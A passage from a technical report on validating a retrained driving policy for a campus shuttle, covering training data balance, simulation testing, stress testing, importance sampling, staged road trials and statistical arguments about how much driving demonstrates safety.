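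| Balance | For every encounter, one pass of a parked vehicle with nobody behind it, and one restart after the path clears |
| Accuracy | In simulation, with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 4 m/s², the labelled response stops the shuttle at least 1 m short of the pedestrian |

The completeness requirement calls for 5,760 encounters across 288 combinations. If such an encounter happens once every 1,000 km, as assumed earlier, collecting them in ordinary service would take 5.76 million km. Nearly all the encounters will therefore have to come from simulation or staged scenes.

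The accuracy requirement also determines where each example begins. If a pedestrian appears five metres ahead, the example has to start well before the van and show the shuttle slowing to about 14 km/h.

Balance is easy to neglect because a very large dataset can still be unbalanced. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policies reacted better to common vehicle models and colours than to rare ones. Similarly, a campus shuttle could brake less reliably for someone in a wheelchair than for students on foot.

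### Why more driving data is not enough

In the NoCrash experiments, ten times as much training data did not improve performance in dense traffic. One reason was what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem, in which a policy stops and then fails to start again. As the amount of training data grew, a larger share of episodes failed after the vehicle had stood still for at least eight seconds with no attempt to accelerate.

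The needless stops come from a shortcut the policy learns, which is to stay still whenever its speed is zero. Suppose the shuttle waits ten seconds for a pedestrian to cross, and the log holds ten frames a second. The correct action is to stay still in the first 99 frames and to move off in the last, so the shortcut is right 99% of the time. Collecting ten times as many recordings of the same kind would not change that percentage. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the vehicle's speed from the image, which made it rely more on visual cues, but some needless stops remained.

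Newer systems still have this fault. Liu and colleagues added a rule that applied the throttle for one second if the vehicle had stood still for 2.5 seconds and detected no other vehicle in front. Time-outs fell from 28.8% of routes to 14.3%, but the infraction score, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.77 to 0.67, and the success rate hardly changed. The rule would be dangerous on the shuttle because it checks only for vehicles, so it could apply the throttle while a pedestrian is standing at the front bumper.

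Chance also affects the result. Training begins from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different seeds and estimated how much its success rate varied:

| Traffic | Random starting weights | Image network already trained on other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 23% | 4% |
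| Regular traffic | 26% | 12% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 38% |

Starting from a pretrained network nearly removed the variation on empty roads but left most of it in dense traffic, which is the more worrying result for the shuttle. Two retrained policies that behave almost identically on the empty campus could therefore behave very differently among pedestrians.

Codevilla and colleagues compared two of their policies that differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles less often and completed more episodes, but it also timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no hazard. A limit on collisions alone would favour this policy without detecting its unnecessary stops.

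### Accepting a retrained policy

The developers should train several policies with different seeds and report results for all of them. If one in five regularly hits pedestrians, the training process is unreliable, and the next retraining may produce another policy that does.

The best test score among the five policies is likely to overstate that policy's true success rate. Suppose all five have a true success rate of 90% and each drives 100 test scenes. By luck alone, the best will score about 93% on average. The chosen policy therefore needs to be tested again on scenes that played no part in the choice. Published scores can have the same bias. For example, the 90% success rate that Codevilla and colleagues report on CARLA's original benchmark came from the best of five seeds.

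Once the developers have chosen a policy, they should freeze it by recording its exact weights, software and sensor settings and allowing no further training. All later evidence then applies only to that version. If they find a fault during testing and retrain the policy to fix it, they have a new version and need to start testing again.

The frozen policy next has to repeat the full obstacle-free suite. Software engineers call this regression testing, or rerunning old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Pass or fail is too coarse a measure. If the old policy stayed within 15 cm of the lane's centre and the new one strays by 30 cm, they may both pass, but the new policy has lost some skill and has less room when passing a cyclist. The suite can reveal such losses early, although matching the old record's statistical strength by driving alone would take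 another 10,000 km without a failure.

After retraining, the developers can also use the empty road to test for false alarms, since nothing there requires an emergency response and any unplanned hard stop is unnecessary. The shuttle's requirements allow one unnecessary hard stop per 500 km, and driving about 1,500 km without one would support that limit with 95% confidence. The test would take at least 50 hours at 30 km/h. It covers only clear roads, so the developers must also count needless stops among parked cars and people on the pavement, and measure how soon the shuttle moves off once its path is clear. One version of the policy, with the same settings throughout, should meet both these limits and the collision limit, because a change that improves one can easily worsen the other.

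## Testing in simulation

After freezing the retrained policy, the developers can simulate thousands of encounters with obstacles without putting anyone at risk. They need to choose closed-loop tests, turn the hazards into scenarios, compare runs with and without an obstacle, and search for rare failures. They also need to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the results to count as evidence.

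### Choosing closed-loop tests

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable. They usually measure the average distance between the path the policy plans and the path a human drove. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this error with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, whose driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher driving score. The seven pairs of values they print give an even weaker correlation of −0.14. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

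Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop performance better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Among eight planners, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, but its collision measure had one of only 0.45. The collision figure is low at least partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, which leaves little to rank them by, and because Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. The planner with the best collision score came fifth of eight in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

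Open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree partly because the planner's actions affect what happens next only in a closed-loop test. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop tests may give a safe path a low score because it differs from the human driver's, and that they usually leave out how other road users would respond. Closed-loop results also depend on the vehicle's controller and the simulator's physics, which do not affect a comparison with a log.

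Some evidence suggests that open-loop error can predict closed-loop performance. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied scenes. The planner with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in the closed loop, and two planners did well in both. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among models of the same design, but not between designs. The shuttle's developers could therefore use open-loop tests to reject poor versions of their own policy with little effort. A good open-loop score is still not evidence that the shuttle stops for people, since Alpamayo-1.5 looked safe on recorded drives but hit stopped cars in simulation.

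### Turning hazards into scenarios

The hazard list names dangers in general terms, and a simulator needs exact positions and speeds. Engineers get from one to the other in stages. Zhang and colleagues define a functional scenario as a description in words and a logical scenario as the same situation with a range for each parameter. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so a simulator can run it. For the parked van, with invented ranges, the stages might be:

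| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches |
| Logical | The pedestrian appears 5–20 m ahead of the shuttle and moves at 2–15 km/h; the shuttle starts 60 m before the van at 15–30 km/h; the light ranges from noon to dusk |
| Concrete | The pedestrian appears 10 m ahead and moves at 5 km/h; the shuttle starts at 30 km/h; it is dusk |

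The ranges should come from the new ODD and from the counts on the shuttle's route. If the developers set them too narrowly, the tests will exclude difficult cases, and nobody will be able to tell from the later statistics that those cases are missing.

Coverage measures describe how much of this space the tests have reached. The simplest is the share of listed hazards that have at least one scenario. A stricter one divides each parameter's range into intervals and counts the combinations tested. With eight parameters and ten intervals each, there are 100 million combinations. Testers can cover every pair of intervals from different parameters in about 120 well-chosen runs, but those runs will miss most failures that need three conditions at once, such as dusk, a child and a wet road. Even full coverage includes only what the developers listed, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method that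 defines an ODD completely.

ISO 34502, an international standard, provides a scenario-based testing framework for hazards that arise without any malfunction. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific way to decide how many tests a scenario needs. Testers rate each concrete case by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, and assume that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass similar ones. These similar cases lie within a radius γ = 1/δ, where δ is the risk of the tested case, so a pass in a dangerous case covers a smaller area and dangerous regions need more tests. Testers add cases until the covered areas give the required confidence.

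That confidence depends on the assumption that neighbouring cases have the same result, which is doubtful for a learned policy. PlanT 2.0's planned speed jumped when the vehicle turned by only 10 to 15 degrees, so two similar cases can have opposite results. The developers should test the assumption by running randomly chosen extra cases in neighbourhoods the policy has supposedly passed.

The braking measure can also mislead, because the method leaves out cases in which a collision is unavoidable. At 30 km/h, with its half-second delay, the shuttle would have to brake at 2.2 m/s² for a pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead, 3.2 m/s² at 15 m and 6.0 m/s² at 10 m. If braking is limited to 4 m/s², the tests would omit the 10 m case. The scenario therefore has to begin on the approach to the van, as the training examples do, and the developers should exclude a case only if no reasonable approach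 speed would have prevented the collision.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same team applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test site in Michigan. They ran each case three times and counted any collision as a failure. The system passed 6 of 14 scenario types. When pedestrians crossed at a crosswalk, it had no collisions in 50 cases. When they crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of 33 cases. A test plan with a single entry for "pedestrian crossing" could have produced either result, depending on where the tester placed the pedestrian, and people on a campus cross both at crosswalks and away from them.

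### Road users that react

The behaviour of simulated road users can change a planner's score. In *CaRL* (2025), a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 90 on nuPlan when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 83 when they reacted to it. The reacting vehicles followed a simple formula that keeps each one in its lane and adjusts its speed to the gap ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that formula with a learned model of traffic, whose vehicles also steer around one another and give way. On a set of difficult scenes, this change alone raised Diffusion Planner's score from 68.8 to 75.7 and lowered a simple rule-based planner's from 62.3 to 57.5, nearly tripling the gap between them.

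Pedestrians are harder to simulate. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, explains that nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists never react because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A replayed pedestrian will walk into the side of a stopped shuttle and will never hesitate in response to the shuttle slowing down.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that reacts to vehicles. It perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, misjudges their distance slightly, and reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds. It can stop, walk, run or step back, and each change takes effect after about a third of a second. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the other side and penalties for being hit, for near misses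 and for taking too long. This training produced behaviour known from studies of real pedestrians, such as accepting smaller gaps after a long wait, and sometimes starting to cross and then retreating.

Vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings in CARLA, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard walking pedestrian. Both figures are far above real collision rates, partly because the simulated drivers did not yield to pedestrians. The model covers only marked crosswalks and does not account for hidden vehicles, so it can't yet represent the student who steps out from behind a van. It matches human behaviour mostly in the direction of each effect, not in its size.

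A simulated pedestrian who reacts realistically can also hide a fault in the planner. If the shuttle fails to brake and the pedestrian jumps back, the simulator records no collision. The developers should run each scenario once with a reacting pedestrian and once with a scripted one who keeps walking. They should also count a run as a failure if only the pedestrian's evasion prevented a collision.

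### Paired tests

When the shuttle collides with something in a scene with a pedestrian, it might have left the road there even without the pedestrian. A paired test checks for this by running the scene twice, with the same starting position, speed, light and traffic, and removing only the pedestrian in the second run. Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive's routes on the same principle.

Suppose the developers run 50 pairs. In 12 of them the shuttle has a collision only when the obstacle is present, and in one it has a collision only when the obstacle is absent. In the other 37 pairs, both runs end the same way, so they give no information about the difference. If the obstacle had no effect, each of the 13 uneven pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at most one head in 13 tosses is:

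(1 + 13)/2¹³ = 14/8,192 = 0.0017

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.0034 (the exact McNemar test). A split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, and only the obstacle differed between the runs, so the developers can conclude that the obstacle causes failures.

The test cannot show whether the policy meets a pass mark, because it ignores the 37 pairs in which both runs had the same outcome. If none of those runs ended in a collision, the shuttle collided in 12 of its 50 runs with the obstacle, or 24%. If all of them did, it collided in 49 of the 50, or 98%. The p-value is 0.0034 in either case.

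The opposite mistake, treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of safety, is more dangerous. Suppose a better policy collides in three of 50 runs with the obstacle and in none of the paired runs without it. Then p is 0.25, which most researchers would call not significant. Yet the shuttle has hit something in 6% of its encounters with the obstacle, which is 600 times the limit of one in 10,000 that the university might set for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. Even if there were no collisions in 50 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

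Paired tests are therefore best for finding causes. The developers can also use them to vary the light, the pedestrian's clothing or the version of the policy. They should record when braking starts and how close the shuttle comes, because slow driving alone can prevent a collision. The pairs need to come from different places on the route, since 50 pairs at one bend mostly show how the shuttle behaves at that bend. Repeating each pair also helps, because a driving system can behave differently in two runs of the same scene. This may explain the one pair that gave the opposite result.

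### Searching for likely failures

Random testing spends most of its time on scenes where nothing difficult happens. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to road vehicles. A second learned policy, the adversary, controls the surroundings and is trained to make the vehicle fail. Training it requires no knowledge of how the vehicle's own policy works.

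An adversary that could do anything would simply throw a pedestrian under the wheels, so the method rewards it for finding failures that are likely to occur. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, use this reward at each step:

R = λ log p(x | s) + 1{failure}

Here x is the disturbance that the adversary chooses in situation s, and p(x | s) is the probability that it would happen naturally. The last term is 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 otherwise, and λ is a small positive constant. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so each unlikely disturbance lowers the adversary's reward.

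In their example, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. At each step, the pedestrian keeps a steady velocity with probability 0.96 or changes it in one of four directions with probability 0.01 each. A sequence of steps with two such changes that ends in a collision is nearly 900,000 times as likely as one of the same length with five, so the adversary ranks the first higher. For the shuttle, the first might be a pedestrian who pauses once in the road, and the second a pedestrian who repeatedly changes speed or direction.

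Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing often produces collisions that no vehicle could have avoided, and keeps finding the same failure. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* instead forces variety by grouping attacks by angle and timing and keeping the best in each group. It then calculates whether the vehicle could have escaped, given one second to react, and discards the 15% of attacks that were inescapable.

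That search took about 30 hours on a graphics processor to find 50 dangerous scenes. Using the real planner and its camera images in the search would have taken about 4,300 hours, roughly 140 times as long, though this figure was calculated and not measured. The saving depends on access to the planner's internal parts, which the researchers needed to build a fast copy of it, and on each attack using a single vehicle and no pedestrians.

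The dangerous scenes that a search finds are largely specific to the planner it attacked. When the researchers retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes found by attacking it, its collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. Scenes found by attacking another planner, SparseDrive, reduced it by only 6.7 points. A list of dangerous scenes from an earlier version of the shuttle's policy may therefore miss the weaknesses of the current one, so the developers need to repeat the search after each retraining. Corso and Kochenderfer show that results from earlier searches can speed up the next one. Lee describes a version of stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing the old and new policies.

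If a search finds a collision, the developers know that the policy can fail in that way, but not how often it will. A search may also find no collisions because it was done poorly, even if the policy can fail.

### Estimating how often failures occur

To estimate a rate, testers can make dangerous scenes more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the natural probability of scene x and q(x) is its probability in the tests, each run receives a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate from n runs is:

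P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ)

F is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the shuttle in one scene in 10,000, but the developers put a crossing in half of their 10,000 runs. The policy fails in 50 runs, all with crossings.

| Scene | Natural probability | Probability in the tests | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 50 |
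| No crossing | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000001, or one failure in a million scenes. A direct calculation gives the same result, because 50 failures in 5,000 crossings is a 1% failure rate, and 1% of one in 10,000 is one in a million. To see 50 failures with ordinary sampling, the developers would need about 50 million runs, instead of the 10,000 they used with importance sampling.

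The policy failed in 1% of crossings, although its overall failure rate was one in a million. If these crossings are pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, 1% is 100 times the limit of one in 10,000 encounters. The overall rate is low because crossings are rare, not because the policy handles them well, so the developers should always report the two rates together.

The estimate is also sensitive to single failures. One failure in a scene without a crossing would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 201 in a million. Even if all 5,000 runs without a crossing succeed, the failure rate in those scenes could still be as high as 600 in a million, at 95% confidence. The tests therefore measure the risk from crossings quite well but the total risk badly. The estimate is also proportional to the natural probability of a crossing. If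 the university's counts show that crossings occur in one scene in 1,000, the estimated rate is ten times as high.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) notes that the ideal test distribution would contain only scenes that end in failure, each in its natural proportion. Building it requires knowing where the failures are, so testers approximate it. A poor approximation can be worse than ordinary sampling. Each run's weight is the product of the ratios at every moment. If testers double or halve the probability of what happens at each of 20 moments, the weights can range from about a millionth to about a million, and a few runs dominate the result. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* explains that this variation can make the method severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that many existing approaches handle only short scenes with few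 moving objects.

Liu and colleagues have nonetheless applied the method to whole trips. At each moment, their simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more common, while the others behave naturally. In the second part of their study, they estimate that Autoware.Universe would crash about three times in 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. An average driver crashes about once in 330,000 miles, so ordinary simulation would take a very long time to measure the crash rate of a system that safe. Liu and colleagues say their method is faster by orders of magnitude. Their result applies to simulated daytime driving in dry weather on roads limited to 30 mph, and the main danger in these tests comes from other vehicles. For a campus, the developers would have to build the same kind of model for pedestrians.

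### Whether the simulator can be believed

Small errors in a simulator can turn a collision into a pass. At 24 km/h, with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 4 m/s², the simulated shuttle stops in 8.9 m and passes a test in which a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. If the real delay is 0.6 s and the real shuttle brakes at only 3.5 m/s², it needs 10.3 m and hits the pedestrian at between 5 and 6 km/h. The delay is easy to get wrong because many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, so a slow policy appears to react at once. The developers should measure the delay on the shuttle's own computer and add it to the simulation.

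*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) provides a useful model for checking a simulator against reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of part of a test site in California and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, paused in the road and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before pausing (4 to 7 metres) and how long the pause lasted (1 to 3 seconds). Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The unsafe runs formed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

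The team then repeated seven of the cases on the real site in 23 runs, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision | 62.5% |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 93.3% |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases, but the one case that was safe in simulation and unsafe on the track matters most to the shuttle. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, measured between their centres. In the first track run, it came within 1.94 m, which Fremont and colleagues describe as a very near miss. The next two runs were safe, at 6.36 m and 5.73 m, so a single track run could easily have missed the problem. One failure in 15 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 28%, and that limit could be higher because it treats repeated runs of five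 cases as independent.

To find out why the results differed, the team measured what had happened in four of the track runs and simulated those conditions again, five times each. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. Other possible causes were sparser lidar data in the simulator, imprecise timing of the pedestrian dummy and different computer hardware. In the track collision, the car's perception system lost track of the dummy for at least a second. In most of the other unsafe runs, the planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support any guarantee about the real car. The simulator and the driving software are now old. Current simulators have much better images, but they need the same comparison before anyone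 relies on them.

A simulator's agreement with accident statistics is weaker evidence of realism when the simulator was fitted to such statistics. Liu and colleagues report that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in real data from Michigan, but their method adjusts the rates of simulated human errors until the crashes match real statistics, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting. The crash rates also describe only the traffic, not how the vehicle under test perceives a person. A stronger check would use data that was not used to build the simulator.

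The university can make several such checks for the shuttle:

| Part of the simulator | Comparison with reality |
|---|---|
| Roads and steering | Feed recorded commands from the 10,000 km into the simulator and compare the resulting paths |
| Brakes and delay | Compare emergency stops on a closed road with the same stops in simulation |
| Sensors | Place a dummy at measured distances and compare when the policy starts to brake, in several kinds of light |
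| Pedestrians | Compare walking speeds, accepted gaps and hesitation with film of the route |

The first check takes little work because the data already exist, but it cannot validate the simulation of obstacles. The sensor check is the most important for a learned policy, which may respond to image details that people do not notice. The policy can brake differently for simulated and real images that look alike to an engineer.

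The developers should state in advance how much disagreement between the simulator and the track they will accept. If the shuttle has to stop at least 1 m from a pedestrian and the simulator's stopping distances are wrong by up to 0.5 m, a simulated pass should require a gap of at least 1.5 m. The developers should also test some of the simulated passes on the track, as well as the failures. Fremont and colleagues chose cases that had failed, narrowly passed or easily passed in simulation. The near miss came from a narrow pass, so they would not have found it if they had tested only the simulated failures.

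## Testing on tracks and roads, and how much driving is enough

Simulation cannot reveal a fault that the simulator does not reproduce, so the shuttle eventually has to drive among real objects and then among people. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk in one chosen scene, from macroscopic risk, the average rate of harm in ordinary use. Track tests are good for measuring microscopic risk, but measuring macroscopic risk usually takes a great deal of driving on real roads. Road driving also produces encounters that nobody thought to list.

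### Adding people in stages

Operators commonly start a new type of automated vehicle on a small scale and expand if there are no surprises, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). The university should define a surprise before testing starts, because people with a launch date to meet may later find reasons to excuse one. Its plan might look like this, with invented figures:

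| Stage | Conditions | Start when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Dummies and soft targets, nobody in the way, up to 30 km/h | The frozen policy has passed in simulation, with a margin for the simulator's errors | The shuttle hits a target it could have avoided, or its stopping distance is more than 0.5 m from the simulated one |
| Quiet campus | Safety driver, up to 15 km/h, early mornings and holidays | The shuttle has completed 300 varied track encounters without a failure | The shuttle touches anyone, or the safety driver has to prevent a collision |
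| Busy campus | Safety driver, term time, up to 30 km/h where the view is clear and 15 km/h past parked vehicles | The shuttle has completed 300 encounters on the quiet campus without a failure | Either of the same two events occurs, or unnecessary hard stops exceed one per 500 km |
| Wider release | No safety driver, only a few shuttles at first | All the evidence together supports the limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters | The shuttle touches anyone, or meets a kind of obstacle outside its ODD |

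On the track, dummies on moving platforms represent pedestrians, and soft targets, padded car shapes that come apart when struck, represent vehicles. A collision damages only equipment, so testers can use full speed from the start. They should run each case several times, because the near miss in Fremont and colleagues' track tests could easily not have occurred in a single run.

Testers also need to know why a run failed. Roboticlab's *V&V of Planning, Decision-Making, and Control* describes logging the true positions of objects, the perception system's output, the commands to the vehicle and its motion. If the shuttle brakes late on the track, these logs would show whether it detected the dummy late, decided late or had slow brakes.

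### What a safety driver can prevent and measure

The 15 km/h limit on the quiet campus follows from how quickly a safety driver can act. The shuttle should start braking within half a second, so the driver needs at least that long to notice that it hasn't, and then about another second to react. With this 1.5 s delay, the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian 10 m ahead only if it is travelling at about 17 km/h or less. At 30 km/h, a safety driver therefore gives little protection to people who step out from behind parked vehicles. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution, testing their overtaking policy in a real car at half the speed at which they had recorded the driving data.

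These figures assume an alert driver. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, which can weaken drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Safety drivers do much the same job, and a shuttle that rarely fails gives them little reason to stay alert. Short shifts and a camera that monitors the driver's gaze would help.

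A disengagement happens when the human takes over from the automated system. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the takeover to find out whether the shuttle would have hit anything. The number of disengagements per kilometre is much less informative, because nervous drivers take over more often and quiet routes need fewer takeovers. If a company's reputation depends on the number, its drivers may also feel pressure to delay taking over.

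A low count can also hide poor driving. In Wang and colleagues' simulated tests, the policy's smallest gap to the car it was overtaking averaged about 20 cm. Such a pass would count as a failure only if the cars touched, but few cyclists would accept a gap that small. The shuttle's developers should record the smallest gap in every encounter, whether or not the driver intervened.

Disengagements may be more useful for tracking progress. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's public road tests, during which Waymo kept updating the software. A falling disengagement rate would suggest that the updates were helping, but converting it into a collision rate would require knowing how many disengagements had prevented a collision.

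### The rule of three

The number of encounters required at each stage comes from a simple calculation. If the shuttle fails in a share p of encounters, its chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers can rule out a given p with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The resulting rule of three is that if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This gives a limit of 1% after 300 encounters without a failure, and it also gives the shuttle's empty-road limit of 0.0003 failures per kilometre. Betschinske and colleagues show that the ISO 21448 standard uses the same formula to set test distances.

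To show that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, the developers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian once every 20 km, that takes 600,000 km. One shuttle running 12 hours a day at 30 km/h would need more than four and a half years, while ten shuttles could do it in under six months. Pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles much less often. At the rate assumed earlier, one per 1,000 km, 30,000 such encounters would take 30 million km.

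The test is also hard to pass. By design, a policy with a failure rate exactly at the limit, one in 10,000 encounters, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. But even a policy ten times safer would fail the test 26% of the time. The shuttle therefore has to be far safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

Kilometres are the wrong unit because the same 600,000 km could contain 30,000 encounters in term time or 600 in the holidays. With 600 encounters and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate per encounter would be 0.5%, which is 50 times too high. The developers could collect encounters faster by driving mostly between lectures, when the paths are full. Betschinske and colleagues call this kind of approach a high-yield route profile and rate its validity as poor. Crowds between lectures may walk slowly and predictably, so 30,000 encounters with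 them would then be weak evidence of how the planner handles a single runner at dusk.

The developers therefore need to define an encounter, for example as any case in which the shuttle would have hit a pedestrian within three seconds if it had kept the same speed and direction. They also need separate counts for adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists, and for each type of movement. If 29,900 of the 30,000 encounters are with adults at a crosswalk, the developers can conclude from the other 100 only that the failure rate for everyone else is below 3%. The rule also assumes that encounters are independent. Encounters with the same students at the same crossing every morning provide less evidence than the same number of independent encounters, and so do repeated track runs of a few staged cases.

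### When the shuttle fails or the software changes

If the shuttle fails in encounter 25,000, the developers cannot extend the standard test until the average looks good again. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this is not allowed because it raises the chance of passing a system that is not safe enough. A test designed from the start to permit one failure would have needed about 47,400 encounters. Suppose the developers plan for 30,000 and extend to 47,400 only if there is exactly one failure. A policy exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure again.

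An advantage of a test plan that permits one failure is that a policy with a failure rate one tenth of the limit would pass it 92% of the time. The plan is reasonable if a failure means stopping 80 cm from someone instead of a metre, but hard to defend if it means hitting a person.

Fixing a serious failure creates a new version, so the encounter count returns to zero and testing starts again on the track. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a version passes by luck. If ten successive versions each have a true failure rate exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The university should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, not only the successful one.

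Restarting after every change is expensive, and it may discourage developers from fixing small faults. A change to the passenger display has less effect on safety than new policy weights. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could give the earlier encounters partial weight, but only if developers have good reason from tests to think the new version is no worse, which is hard to establish for a retrained policy.

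### Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and the replies

The best-known argument about test mileage concerns deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For each rate, Kalra and Paddock found the distance needed to answer three questions at 95% confidence:

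| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The vehicles' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

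The first row again comes from the rule of three, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test driving before release.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a weak objection to Kalra and Paddock's estimates, because their 11-billion-mile case would involve about 99 deaths and they recommend the normal approximation only when there are more than 30. Their 275-million-mile figure does not use the approximation.

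Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the first distance in the table. It still does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. At the 2013 average death rate, that distance would produce only about three deaths, so even one death would leave the comparison inconclusive. Waymo also drove those miles after release, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument about testing before release.

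**Combining sources of evidence.** Other replies accept the calculation but look for ways to need less driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe splitting the failure rate in two:

failures per km = P(failure given an encounter) × encounters per km

The university could measure the first factor with staged encounters and the second by filming the route. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, their product has at least 95% confidence. But the factors may not be independent, because the shuttle's driving affects how often people step in front of it. Staged encounters may also differ from real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and found that none could fully replace road tests.

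Zhao and colleagues point out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a vehicle before its road tests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the driving began. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version of this approach, designed to avoid optimistic bias.

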